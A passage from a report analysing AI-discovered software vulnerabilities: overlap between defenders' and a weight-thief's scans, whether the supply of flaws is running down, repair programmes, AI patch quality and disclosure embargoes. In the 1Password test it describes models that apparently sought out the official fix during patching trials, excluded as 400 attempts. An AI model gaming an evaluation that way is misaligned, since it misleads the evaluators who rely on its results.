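The 75% matters more to a thief, because flaws that the stolen model can't find are of no use to the thief even if Microsoft hasn't fixed them. Since defenders must find a flaw before they can fix it, f for these severe flaws must have been at least 0.75. That is far above RAND's 5.7% a year, although nobody outside Microsoft knows how many of the flaws its engineers found with AI and how many came from outside researchers.

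The low figure of 16 shared flaws out of 70 covers only the flaws that remained after the repairs. If several models find a flaw easily, Microsoft or someone who reports flaws to Microsoft will probably find it too. Such flaws would tend to be fixed first, leaving the ones that are hard to find.

The counts support this explanation. The 138 findings that no longer worked correspond to 58 fixes, or about 2.4 findings per fix, while the 110 that still worked correspond to 70 flaws, or about 1.6 findings per flaw. The comparison is rough, because one fix can block the route to several flaws. Still, the models' original lists probably overlapped more than the 70 remaining flaws suggest.

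The 75% could be too high if the models recalled some flaws instead of discovering them, which may happen when Microsoft publishes a fix before a model's training ends. Every such finding would count as repaired, raising the percentage. From the dates, Kim and colleagues concluded that this could apply to at most 27 of the 248 findings, of which 26 match a fix from the nine months. In the worst case, all 26 would be among the 48 repaired severe findings. Removing them would leave 22 repaired out of 38, or 58%.

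The actual effect is probably smaller. Kim and colleagues also checked whether models did better on flaws Microsoft fixed before the models' training ended than on flaws it fixed afterwards. They found no clear difference, though they had too little data to rule out a moderate one.

### When the thief searches longer or better

Even with the same model, defenders miss flaws if they stop searching sooner than the thief. In HoF-Bench, a single pass found on average 68% of what the same model found in four, so f is likely to be about two thirds at best if defenders scan once and the thief scans four times. Longer individual searches also find more flaws. GPT-6 Sol found 43 of its 116 Windows flaws in the last third of its budget.

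A thief could also have a better harness than the defenders. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a bare request to look for flaws with detailed instructions on what to look for and how to avoid false alarms. The detailed instructions raised the average number of flaws found per scan from 30.5 to 71.5 for GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, but only from 80 to 86.5 for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models tested. If that pattern holds for other programs, a better harness would add less to a model strong enough to be worth stealing, and the defenders' choice of harness would matter most when they use a weaker model.

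Defenders can pool their searches. Ten companies that scan the same library with different models will find more flaws together than any of them would alone. But each company also has other software to check, while a thief can spend the whole budget on a single target.

### Duplicate reports

Maintainers see overlap directly when several people report the same bug. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes the kernel's new documentation, which says that several researchers using such tools often find the same bug on the same day.

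The bug reporters could hardly have copied each other. They were writing to a private mailing list where they couldn't see each other's reports, as Tom's Hardware explained in *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* (2026).

Other developers gave similar accounts on oss-security, a mailing list for open-source security, in a discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote that he had seen independent groups report the same flaw while it was still under embargo. The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to accept a fix.

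Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, gave the only number, estimating that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once. If so, at least half of the valid reports describe a bug that someone else also reported. For example, if 90 valid bugs come in and 30 of them have two reporters each, 60 of the 120 reports overlap with another report.

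Bagnall added that the invalid reports had so far all differed from one another. Similarly, in scans by Tal and colleagues, findings that matched the reference were far more likely than the others to appear every time.

However, ROI AI (2026), a company that reports flaws found with AI, wrote in the same discussion that it had seen "little evidence" of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate. If half of all reports overlapped, as at Samba, a dozen in a row without a duplicate would be very unlikely. But this is a small sample from one project, and the maintainers may not have checked every report.

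Duplicate reports are an imperfect guide to f. They come mostly from people who run popular tools on popular software. If a thief had a stronger model or chose a less popular target, the true overlap would be lower than the duplicates suggest. But duplicates also undercount the people who could find a given flaw, because later searchers have no reason to report it once a fix is out, and people who intend to use or sell it don't report it at all.

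### Estimating what nobody has found

Researchers can also use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

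For software, suppose one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. The estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If one search finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 flaws. Together the searches have found 80 different flaws, so about 20 should be left. Garfinkel and Dafoe used the same formula in reverse, assuming a total number of flaws and calculating the overlap from it.

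The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Shared blind spots break both assumptions. Suppose the program in the example has 200 flaws, 100 of which neither search could find. The two lists could be the same as before, and the estimate would still be 100. The defenders would believe that they had found 80% of the flaws when they had found only 40%.

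Galea Curmi and Wilde's data show how large this error can be. GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 flaws per scan and 160 different flaws across two scans, so both scans found 82 of them. The formula gives an estimated total of at most 179 flaws. But the 24 configurations together confirmed 265, so an estimate from GLM-5.3's scans alone would have missed at least 86 flaws, about a third of those known. Simecek and colleagues likewise found that repeated passes by one model were more alike than independent searches would be.

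This error matters less when the threat is a stolen copy of the model defenders use. A thief with a copy of GLM-5.3 would probably also miss most of the 105 flaws that only other models found. If GLM-5.3 can find about 179 flaws, defenders who had scanned twice with it would already have found about 90% of what the thief could find with the same harness. They would still be exposed to attackers using other models.

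However, even a model's own repeated scans reveal little about the flaws it rarely finds. If a model notices a flaw in one run out of 50, two scans will almost certainly miss it, and the formula will not account for it. A thief might find it by running the stolen copy hundreds of times. In the Windows test, 58 of the 76 flaws found only in GPT-6 Sol's extra runs appeared in only one run each, which suggests that such flaws are common.

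## Whether the supply of flaws runs down

How much defenders limit a thief by fixing flaws depends on how many flaws the program had. Suppose they fix 45. If the program had 50, the thief can find at most five more, but if it had 5,000, there are still 4,955 left to find.

Lbath and colleagues call these two cases sparse and plentiful, terms they take from Bruce Schneier's 2014 essay in *The Atlantic* on whether US hackers should fix security holes or exploit them. Fixing makes more sense if flaws are sparse, because each repair then removes a noticeable part of what an enemy could find.

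### Why duplicate finds don't prove that flaws are few

Linux developers complain about duplicate reports, which could arise because few flaws are left or because some flaws are much easier to find than others. In the second case, the duplicates don't show that few flaws are left, and capture-recapture fails for the same reason.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which 20 are easy to find and 980 are hard. Any one search has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. An average search finds 28 flaws, and a second searcher would also find about 59% of them. If every flaw were equally easy to find, that much overlap would mean the program had only about 47 flaws.

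Suppose defenders fix every flaw they find after each search. The number of new flaws per search drops by almost two thirds once the easy ones are gone, and then hardly changes. The third search still finds about ten, and the tenth finds about nine. Defenders who saw only the first drop might think the program had few flaws left.

Real software is uneven in a similar way. In the Windows test, Kim and colleagues compared three components that read disk formats with the other nine. They reported flaws in 33 of every 1,000 functions that the models examined in the disk-format components, and in about three of every 1,000 in the others. Either the disk-format code has many more flaws or its flaws are easier to find. Either way, a rapid fall in new finds there would be weak evidence about the rest of Windows.

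### The debate before AI

Long before language models could find flaws, researchers disagreed about whether the supply runs down. According to Lbath and colleagues, Rescorla (2005) found no clear depletion in mature software, while Ozment and Schechter (2006) found that flaws in the OpenBSD operating system declined after years of security audits.

A result like Rescorla's makes the title of his paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a serious question. If fixing flaws doesn't noticeably reduce the supply, defenders gain little from each fix, while publishing it shows attackers what to exploit on machines that haven't installed it.

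Both results could be right, since years of audits might deplete one system while less thorough searching leaves others much as they were. Depletion is also hard to measure by counting reported flaws. The count can fall because few flaws remain or because people have stopped looking. It can also rise when a new tool arrives, even though every repair reduces the supply, and this problem affects most of the evidence from 2026.

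### How quickly one search runs dry

The Windows test avoids part of the problem because Kim and colleagues held the amount of searching constant. They let each model write up to 3 million tokens on each of the 12 components and counted the new flaws it reported in each successive million.

| Model | First million | Second million | Third million | α, from first and third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | 0.16 |
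| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 2.6 |

The last column gives α from Lohn and Jackson's formula for how discoveries slow down, treating each million tokens as a week of searching. If α is above 1, a search eventually runs out of flaws to find. Grok's α is within the range they gave for simple fuzzers (2 to 4), while Sol's is below the 0.4 they gave for people in bug bounty programmes.

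Grok had nearly stopped finding new flaws in Windows, though it kept submitting reports. Only one of the 12 reports it wrote in the last million tokens described a new, valid flaw. Windows still had flaws to find, since Sol found 116 in the same components. A falling count therefore shows that one model with one set of tools is reaching its limit, and the software may still have many flaws.

That limit would help if Grok's weights were stolen. If defenders had already run Grok for this long and fixed the flaws it found, the thief would find few others in these components without searching in a different way. Sol's weights would be much more useful to a thief, because Sol was still finding flaws when its budget ran out.

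However, Sol's low α is only a rough estimate. Comparing its first and second million tokens gives an α of about 1.2, which would mean that the search does run out of flaws. Kim and colleagues' three sets of Sol searches with the same disassembler averaged 46 flaws in the first million tokens and 24 in the second. Only one set continued to a third million, so the rebound to 43 may have been luck.

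Some other models were also still finding flaws at the end. Claude Opus 5 found 14 of its 56 flaws in the last million tokens, and Kimi K3 found 8 of its 15. On average, each model had looked at only 9 to 27% of a component's functions.

New flaws became more expensive to find, but not nearly expensive enough to stop a thief who could afford the hardware to run the model. In the main test, the 46 still-working flaws that Sol found cost about $94 each. The 120 extra searches with Sol cost about $27,500, or about $360 for each of the 76 still-working flaws they added. Some of these searches were deliberately run without a disassembler or other aids, so the cost with full tools might be lower.

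Kim and colleagues did not run a new search on the September version of Windows. Such a search might have found severe flaws other than the ones Microsoft had fixed.

### Firefox, curl and Linux

According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox with Opus 4.6 and, only two versions later, 271 with Mythos Preview. Most of the 271 were presumably already there when Opus 4.6 searched, so the 22 were only the flaws it could find, not all that Firefox had. Mythos Preview may turn out to have missed flaws too.

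Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite would gain support if Mythos Preview searched later versions just as hard and found far fewer. Counts from two different models can't show a decline. Chrome's developers still fixed 1,072 bugs in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. By then they had fixed more bugs in 2026 than in the previous eight years.

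Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, plotted the project's records in April to see whether its supply of bugs was running down. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), he reasoned that a tool can find many bugs quickly only if they are already in the code, so finding and fixing them should eventually reduce the supply. But his curves had not begun to fall, and he concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He wondered whether the rate of fixing might rise before it fell, and warned that one project is weak evidence.

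Six months later, the supply of flaws had not run out. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced that curl's 14 October release would fix 22 security flaws. One was serious enough for the project to bring the release forward by a few weeks.

Linux shows an even steeper rise. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) reports that developers recorded about 500 vulnerabilities for version 6.9 of the kernel, roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote in a post that work was not slowing down even in old parts of the kernel that should be "stable".

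An attacker couldn't use all of the flaws in these totals. TechSpot estimates that thousands of flaws probably remain in the kernel's 40 million or so lines of code, but says most of the recorded flaws are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. A thief who wants to break into an ordinary server gains nothing from a flaw in a driver that the server doesn't load.

In November, Linus Torvalds said that AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber AI-generated bug reports in one part of the kernel, according to Tom's Hardware. That part was the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which runs small programs inside the kernel. Torvalds thought the balance might be starting to shift, though he said that most other areas had not reached that point. When fixes outnumber reports, the backlog of known bugs shrinks, but that can happen while searchers are still finding new bugs at the same rate.

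### Flaws that are more than ten years old

Old flaws, such as those written ten years ago, offer a better test of depletion because their supply grows only as younger flaws age. If searchers are using up that supply, reports of old flaws should eventually fall, even if programmers keep making new mistakes.

Reports of old, serious flaws haven't fallen yet. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws rated High or Critical that had been in the code for at least ten years. From July to October 2026, people reported these flaws 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025, depending on the type of software. The researchers see "no sign of exhaustion so far" in the code they could date.

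Most of this rise was in line with the general increase in reports. Among flaws with a known age, the share that were old grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The measure also covers little software outside the Linux kernel, because the researchers could date only 2 to 3% of the records for other software.

Severity ratings show a similar pattern. The share of all records rated High or Critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, and the rise remained when Lbath and colleagues compared the same issuers and the same types of flaw. If searchers had already found most of the serious flaws, that share should have fallen.

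This evidence makes it unlikely that defenders had nearly exhausted the supply of flaws by October. It doesn't show that the supply is endless, because reports would also rise steeply in the first year of clearing a large but finite backlog.

### Whether the surge will end

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code. Lbath and colleagues attribute this forecast to Heather Adkins of Google, who posted a conceptual graph of it in August, and to LWN's report on the 2026 Linux maintainers summit. A commenter quoted in the Hacker News discussion *Significant Raise of Reports* suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, so "we could in fact be purging a long backlog".

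Even if that is right, the decline may be slow. Lbath and colleagues sketched a scenario, based partly on what happened after earlier advances in fuzzing and auditing, in which the rate of findings peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months. A year after the peak, searchers would still be finding flaws at 44 to 71% of the highest rate.

Critics of the forecast reply that new code and stronger models will replenish the supply of flaws. Resilient Cyber's *The Attack Surface Exponential* cites the growth of GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, which more than 36 million developers joined in a single year. But for a thief with a particular target, only the new code in that target matters, and its owner can scan that code before release.

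History supports the argument about stronger models. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, recalls that an improved kind of fuzzing suddenly exposed many flaws in almost any code that read structured input. Security engineers had assumed that the rate of discovery would stay roughly the same, but the new tool proved them wrong, and AI has now done so again.

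Better tools may help a stolen model find more flaws, even though the model itself doesn't improve. In the Windows test, Sol found an average of 70 flaws using 2 million tokens per component with the free disassembler Ghidra, and 85 to 87 with two alternatives. After 1 million tokens, the counts with the alternatives were about the same as with Ghidra or slightly lower, so the better tools seem to have helped Sol keep finding flaws after the easier ones. Kim and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance. If the effect is real, a thief using different tools could still find flaws after defenders had found all they could with the same model and their own tools.

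Defenders can also reduce the supply of flaws without finding each one. Gaynor describes an old program of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database query allowed SQL injection. The team wrote one safe function for sending queries, converted every query to use it, and made the build system reject any other method. This removed thousands of flaws in a week or two and prevented programmers from reintroducing them. TechSpot reports that Linux maintainers similarly removed dozens of known flaws by deleting old drivers and the subsystem for ISDN, an outdated kind of telephone connection.

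Gaynor admits that not every flaw has such a remedy, but he judges that one exists for six of the ten most common causes of the vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in 2025, including the top three.

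## Whether the flaws that AI finds get fixed

Unless a redesign removes a flaw, somebody has to write, check and release a fix for it. Several companies now run programmes to get AI-found flaws fixed, with very different results. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers have fixed 82 of the 87 flaws that Google's Big Sleep agent reported, but only 165 of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check have led to fixes.

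### How the repair programmes work

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a forerunner of these programmes, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which announced its results in August 2025. Teams built AI systems that searched open-source projects for flaws and patched them. The organisers had planted flaws in the projects so they could check the systems' answers. The teams did not have to persuade busy maintainers to accept their patches.

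Google uses two AI agents on real software. Big Sleep finds flaws and was reporting zero-days by 2024. CodeMender writes fixes, tests whether each one removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, and forwards only those that pass. By October 2025, Google had added 72 of CodeMender's security fixes to open-source projects.

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, partners mostly scan their own software, so the people who receive the findings can also change the code. Anthropic said in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed. It gave only indirect evidence of fixes, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times as many patches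 as usual.

Findings from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software go through more steps. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without these checks, in some cases because the maintainer has asked for them. Anthropic then waits for the maintainer to write and release a fix.

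OpenAI's Daybreak programme also offers help with fixing flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduces a part of the programme in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits ask maintainers what help their project needs, then work with them and use OpenAI's models to look for flaws. Before reporting a flaw, an engineer reproduces it, checks it against the project's documentation, removes duplicates and corrects the severity rating. The engineers also write and test patches, but the maintainer decides whether to merge them into the official code.

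In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects and proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers had merged 37, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of these were new tests or small improvements with no direct effect on security. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, responded fastest, writing and merging fixes for eight privately reported issues within hours.

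### Anthropic's findings from scan to patch

Anthropic publishes the most detailed counts. By 22 May, reviewers had confirmed about nine in ten of the severe findings they checked. Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed severe flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90-day disclosure period. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. And maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

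Maintainers seem to have dealt with the severe flaws first. They had patched 22, or about 2%, of the 1,066 less serious flaws reported. Both counts come from subtracting the severe flaws from the totals that Coopersmith quoted for the same day.

The next table compares the May figures with those on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
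| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those five months, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms or describe flaws that a maintainer reasonably decides not to fix. By November, maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, almost six times the number of flaws they had patched.

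Lack of time can't explain most of the shortfall in patches. About two thirds of the reports were less than five and a half months old, so maintainers may have needed more time for those. But Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports directly by 22 May, and Lbath and colleagues count only 165 patches for all its direct reports by 2 November. Maintainers had therefore patched at most 15% of those 1,129 after more than five months.

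Maintainers may be fixing a much larger share of the reports that a security firm had checked. Subtracting the direct reports from the May total leaves about 467 checked reports, and by November maintainers had patched 464 flaws reported this way. Some of those patches were surely for later reports, but the counts are consistent with maintainers having fixed nearly every checked report that was more than five months old. The estimate of p = 0.25 for volunteer projects could therefore rise a good deal as newer reports age.

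Of the 1,129 direct reports that Anthropic had sent by May, Mythos Preview rated only 175 high or critical, and Anthropic gives severe findings priority for outside review. Many of the unpatched flaws in these reports may therefore be of little use to a thief.

Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the flaws that reviewers have confirmed. But some need no new report, because someone else has already reported them or attackers can't normally reach the flawed code.

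Outsiders can't yet examine most of these findings, because Anthropic keeps the details secret until the disclosure period ends. It publishes a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report, 7,349 in all. A hash is a short code computed from the details, and people can use it later to confirm that Anthropic has not changed them.

### Why some programmes get more flaws fixed

Lbath and colleagues compared nine sets of reports and grouped them by how they reached the owner of the code.

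| Programme | How reports reached the owner | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the owner's workflow | 16,952 of 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Curated reports | 351 of 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Curated reports | 82 of 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated reports | 36 of 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 2,168 of 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 506 of 2,118 | 24% |
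| Anthropic, checked by a firm | In bulk | 464 of 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 165 of 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | In bulk | 130 of 1,060 | 12% |

(The dashboard puts nine of Anthropic's checked reports in the direct group.)

Three programs provide a baseline from before AI: OSS-Fuzz, which continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects; syzbot, which does the same for the Linux kernel; and Project Zero, a team of human experts at Google. Maintainers fixed 71% of OSS-Fuzz's reports within 90 days but only 26% of syzbot's. Many reports were therefore already going unfixed before language models could find flaws.

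How a flaw reaches the people who can fix it might matter, partly because companies fix flaws faster in their own code. An outside finder who sends a few well-checked reports can answer questions about each one. A maintainer who gets 50 reports from a stranger has to work out which are real and which are urgent before fixing any.

The table doesn't prove that the route causes the difference, as Lbath and colleagues acknowledge. The programmes searched different software and found flaws of different severity, and their reports differed in accuracy and age. The two 90-day figures measure every report over the same amount of time, but most of the others count all reports up to a certain date. If a programme sent the same number of reports every day for 200 days, and maintainers fixed each one after exactly 100 days, only half the reports would have been fixed by the last day, although all of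 them would be fixed eventually.

Patch the Planet also doesn't fit well in the bulk group, because its engineers check every security finding and write many of the patches. Yet the share of its findings that has been fixed is about the same as for Anthropic's checked reports, so careful checking evidently isn't enough to get most findings fixed quickly. The programme may also count bugs that an attacker couldn't use, which maintainers have less reason to fix quickly.

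At the time of an earlier count on the programme's website, most of the unfixed issues were waiting for someone to write a patch. Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, and 1,376 of them had no patch yet. The engineers had written patches for the other 679, of which maintainers had merged 472 (70%) and had yet to decide on 207. However, the engineers may have started with the easiest issues, so maintainers might not accept later patches as readily.

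The table has no figures for Mozilla, Chrome and Microsoft, which all released many more fixes after scanning their own code. Lbath and colleagues had counts of those fixes but not of the known flaws, so the counts don't show what share of its findings each company fixes.

### How long a fix takes

The longest record comes from the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and gives them 120 days to produce a fix. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 of its notices and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

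None of the notices in the sample credits an AI system, so the result doesn't show how quickly software makers fix flaws that AI finds. It does suggest that the surge in new reports hasn't made them slower with ordinary ones. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, which may be an early sign of strain, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixes. The median also leaves out unfixed flaws, so it understates how long a typical reported flaw stays open.

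Chrome's developers fixed flaws from reports that named an AI system in a median of 16 to 26 days in 2026, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general. The AI reports might have contained better evidence or described more urgent flaws, but the medians alone can't show why they were fixed faster. At least in a well-staffed project, the use of AI to find a flaw doesn't seem to slow the repair.

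Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a severe flaw. That average could include only the flaws they had already patched, 75 of 530. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 1 May and the fix took 60 days, it could not have counted towards an average published on 22 May. The true average must be longer, perhaps much longer.

A quick fix can disrupt several attackers at once. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox, which Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which teams demonstrate working exploits. According to OpenAI, five of the six Firefox entries were withdrawn because of the patch, and nobody demonstrated a Firefox exploit at the event. If those teams were all relying on the same flaw, one patch undid months of each team's work. But OpenAI is describing its own success and doesn't explain why each team withdrew.

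OpenAI also found five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Three of them were found and fixed within days of entering the code. A thief would have had almost no time to use those three, however good the stolen model was.

### The work that reports create

In 2025, only about 5% of the reports that curl received described a real flaw, so its maintainers spent much of their time rejecting bad ones. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026. Lbath and colleagues write that by October, Daniel Stenberg was instead describing a large volume of high-quality reports.

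More accurate reports can mean more work for maintainers. They can close a false report after showing that it's wrong, but a real flaw requires a patch, tests, a release and usually a public notice. If a team gets 100 reports a month and 5% are real, it has five flaws to fix. If 50% are real, it has 50 to fix and still has to read all 100 reports.

Anthropic says that several maintainers lacked the capacity to keep up, and some asked it to send reports more slowly to give them more time to design patches. Even projects pleased with Patch the Planet described a backlog. One maintainer praised the findings but added, "It will take us a while to get through them all." Another project had received hundreds of usable bug reports, many with proposed fixes. Trail of Bits chose these comments to promote the programme, so it had no reason to exaggerate the backlog.

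Maintainers also have to deal with reports from many more people. The CVE entries for January to October 2026 credit 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or teams with no previous credit. Newcomers are less likely to know what a project regards as a vulnerability or what evidence its maintainers want.

Trail of Bits thinks software can take over part of this work. Even simple AI tools are good at spotting duplicates, especially when they compare the lines of code involved. Filtering out false alarms and correcting severity ratings are harder, because models tend to rate everything as critical unless someone tells them how a project judges severity. The Python library pyca/cryptography's security documentation sharply reduced the number of false alarms. A project can write such a document once and ask anyone looking for flaws to give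 it to their model.

These measures give maintainers a cleaner list of flaws, but someone still has to fix them. Lbath and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for reviews, patches and the adaptation of fixes to older versions before paying for more searching.

### Whether AI can write the fixes

Models have become better at writing patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated an earlier test with 63 flaws from a study of the AIxCC contest. The 2025 baseline, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly fixed 33. By early 2026, the best agents fixed about 45 and the weakest about 36.

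Models did much worse at fixing harder flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a test on six flaws in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The researchers chose flaws that required changes in several places and were recent enough that the official fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

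The researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in the versions that OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved security workers. For each flaw, they used nine sets of instructions in three software environments and repeated each combination 20 times. This gave 540 patches per model and flaw, or 6,480 in total. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model had apparently gone looking for the official fix, and sorted the other 6,080 into groups:

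| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without harming anything else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean fixes. When the instructions deliberately included wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it, only 15% were. When all the information was correct, the share was still only 31%, so bad guidance explains a small part of the failure rate.

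These percentages probably don't apply to ordinary flaws, many of which need only a small change in one place. After publication, 1Password also acknowledged feedback that its cost limits and default settings may have reduced the models' performance. However, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), 1Password concedes in the paper that its grading system missed most of the defects it was supposed to catch. If so, some patches graded as clean were faulty, and the true success rate was below 26%.

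Success rates for AI patching vary so much between tests that no single rate describes it in general. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark of real flaws on which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81 to 84%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) used another benchmark to examine 319 AI-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. It found that 24.8% of the patches were fully correct, while 51.4% neither fixed the flaw nor kept the program working properly.

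A low success rate would matter little if someone could cheaply pick out the good patches. In the 1Password test, each attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including an automated check. If about one attempt in four succeeds, a clean patch costs roughly $8 to $11. These figures exclude the work of confirming that a patch fully closes the flaw and preserves everything the program is supposed to do.

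AI can do some of that checking, but not yet well enough to replace people. On a benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, a language model agreed with a careful human reviewer on about 85% of fixes. Suppose such a model judged 100 patches, 26 of them clean and the rest faulty, and was right 85% of the time for each kind. It would accept about 22 clean patches and 11 faulty ones, so a third of those it accepted would be faulty. Anthropic advised 1Password to test patches by running them and to keep human experts as the final reviewers.

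Careful filtering may already work in some companies. Lbath and colleagues report that only 0.53% of fixes from the Defense Factory, a pipeline OpenAI runs for its partners, were later undone. That is a much better result than 1Password's, but it covers only patches that passed the pipeline's checks. Teams usually undo a fix because it has caused visible trouble, so a patch that leaves the flaw open but keeps the program working may go unnoticed.

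More than a third of the patches that 1Password classed as fixing the flaw blocked the known way of reaching the dangerous code but left that code in place. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered certain characters out of the user's input when they should have replaced the unsafe component that processed it. Another input might still reach that component. If a maintainer released such a patch, the programmes would count the flaw as fixed, but a thief with a capable model could look for a way around the patch.

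## How disclosure rules cope when many people find the same flaw

A patch that removes dangerous code takes longer to write than one that blocks a single route to it, so maintainers usually want the finder to keep the flaw secret while they work. Coordinated disclosure gives them that time, and its usual 90-day deadline stops them from ignoring the report indefinitely. Users benefit from the secrecy only if no attacker finds the flaw in the meantime, because users who haven't been told about it don't know to turn off the faulty feature or disconnect the machine.

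Disclosure arrangements are mostly informal. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers to answer every report quickly, even if only to acknowledge it, and to promise only dates they can keep. GitHub's private reporting tool has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, so the maintainer and the finder must agree on the timing themselves.

### How rediscovery changes the best embargo

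If other people find a flaw at a constant rate of r per day, the chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of T days is:

1 − e^(−rT)

The example below compares two rates of rediscovery. The low rate is 5.7% a year, which Ablon and Bogart estimated from a private collection of exploits. It makes r about 0.00016. The high rate assumes that someone else finds a third of all flaws within 90 days, which makes r about 0.0045, or 28 times as high. The one-third figure comes from Bagnall's rough estimate for duplicate reports at Samba, though he gave no time limit.

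A longer embargo also helps, because maintainers make more mistakes when they hurry. The table's figures for the chance of a faulty fix are invented. Each total adds the risk of a faulty fix to the risk of rediscovery, which treats the two as equally harmful.

| Embargo | Faulty fix (assumed) | Rediscovery at the low rate | Total | Rediscovery at the high rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20% | 0.1% | 20.1% | 3.1% | 23.1% |
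| 14 days | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% | 6.1% | 16.1% |
| 30 days | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| 90 days | 2% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 33.3% | 35.3% |

At the low rate, 90 days is the best of the four choices, but at the high rate 14 days is best and 90 days is easily the worst. However, many people who rediscover a flaw report it rather than exploit it. If only one rediscovery in five leads to an attack, the best choice at the high rate becomes 30 days.

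Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery is also a simplification. Linux developers often see duplicate reports within days, which even a one-week embargo can't prevent, though it gives a hostile finder less time to use the flaw in secret than a longer one would. At the high rate, another party knows about the average flaw for about 16 days of a 90-day embargo, compared with less than one day at the low rate.

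### Which rules have changed

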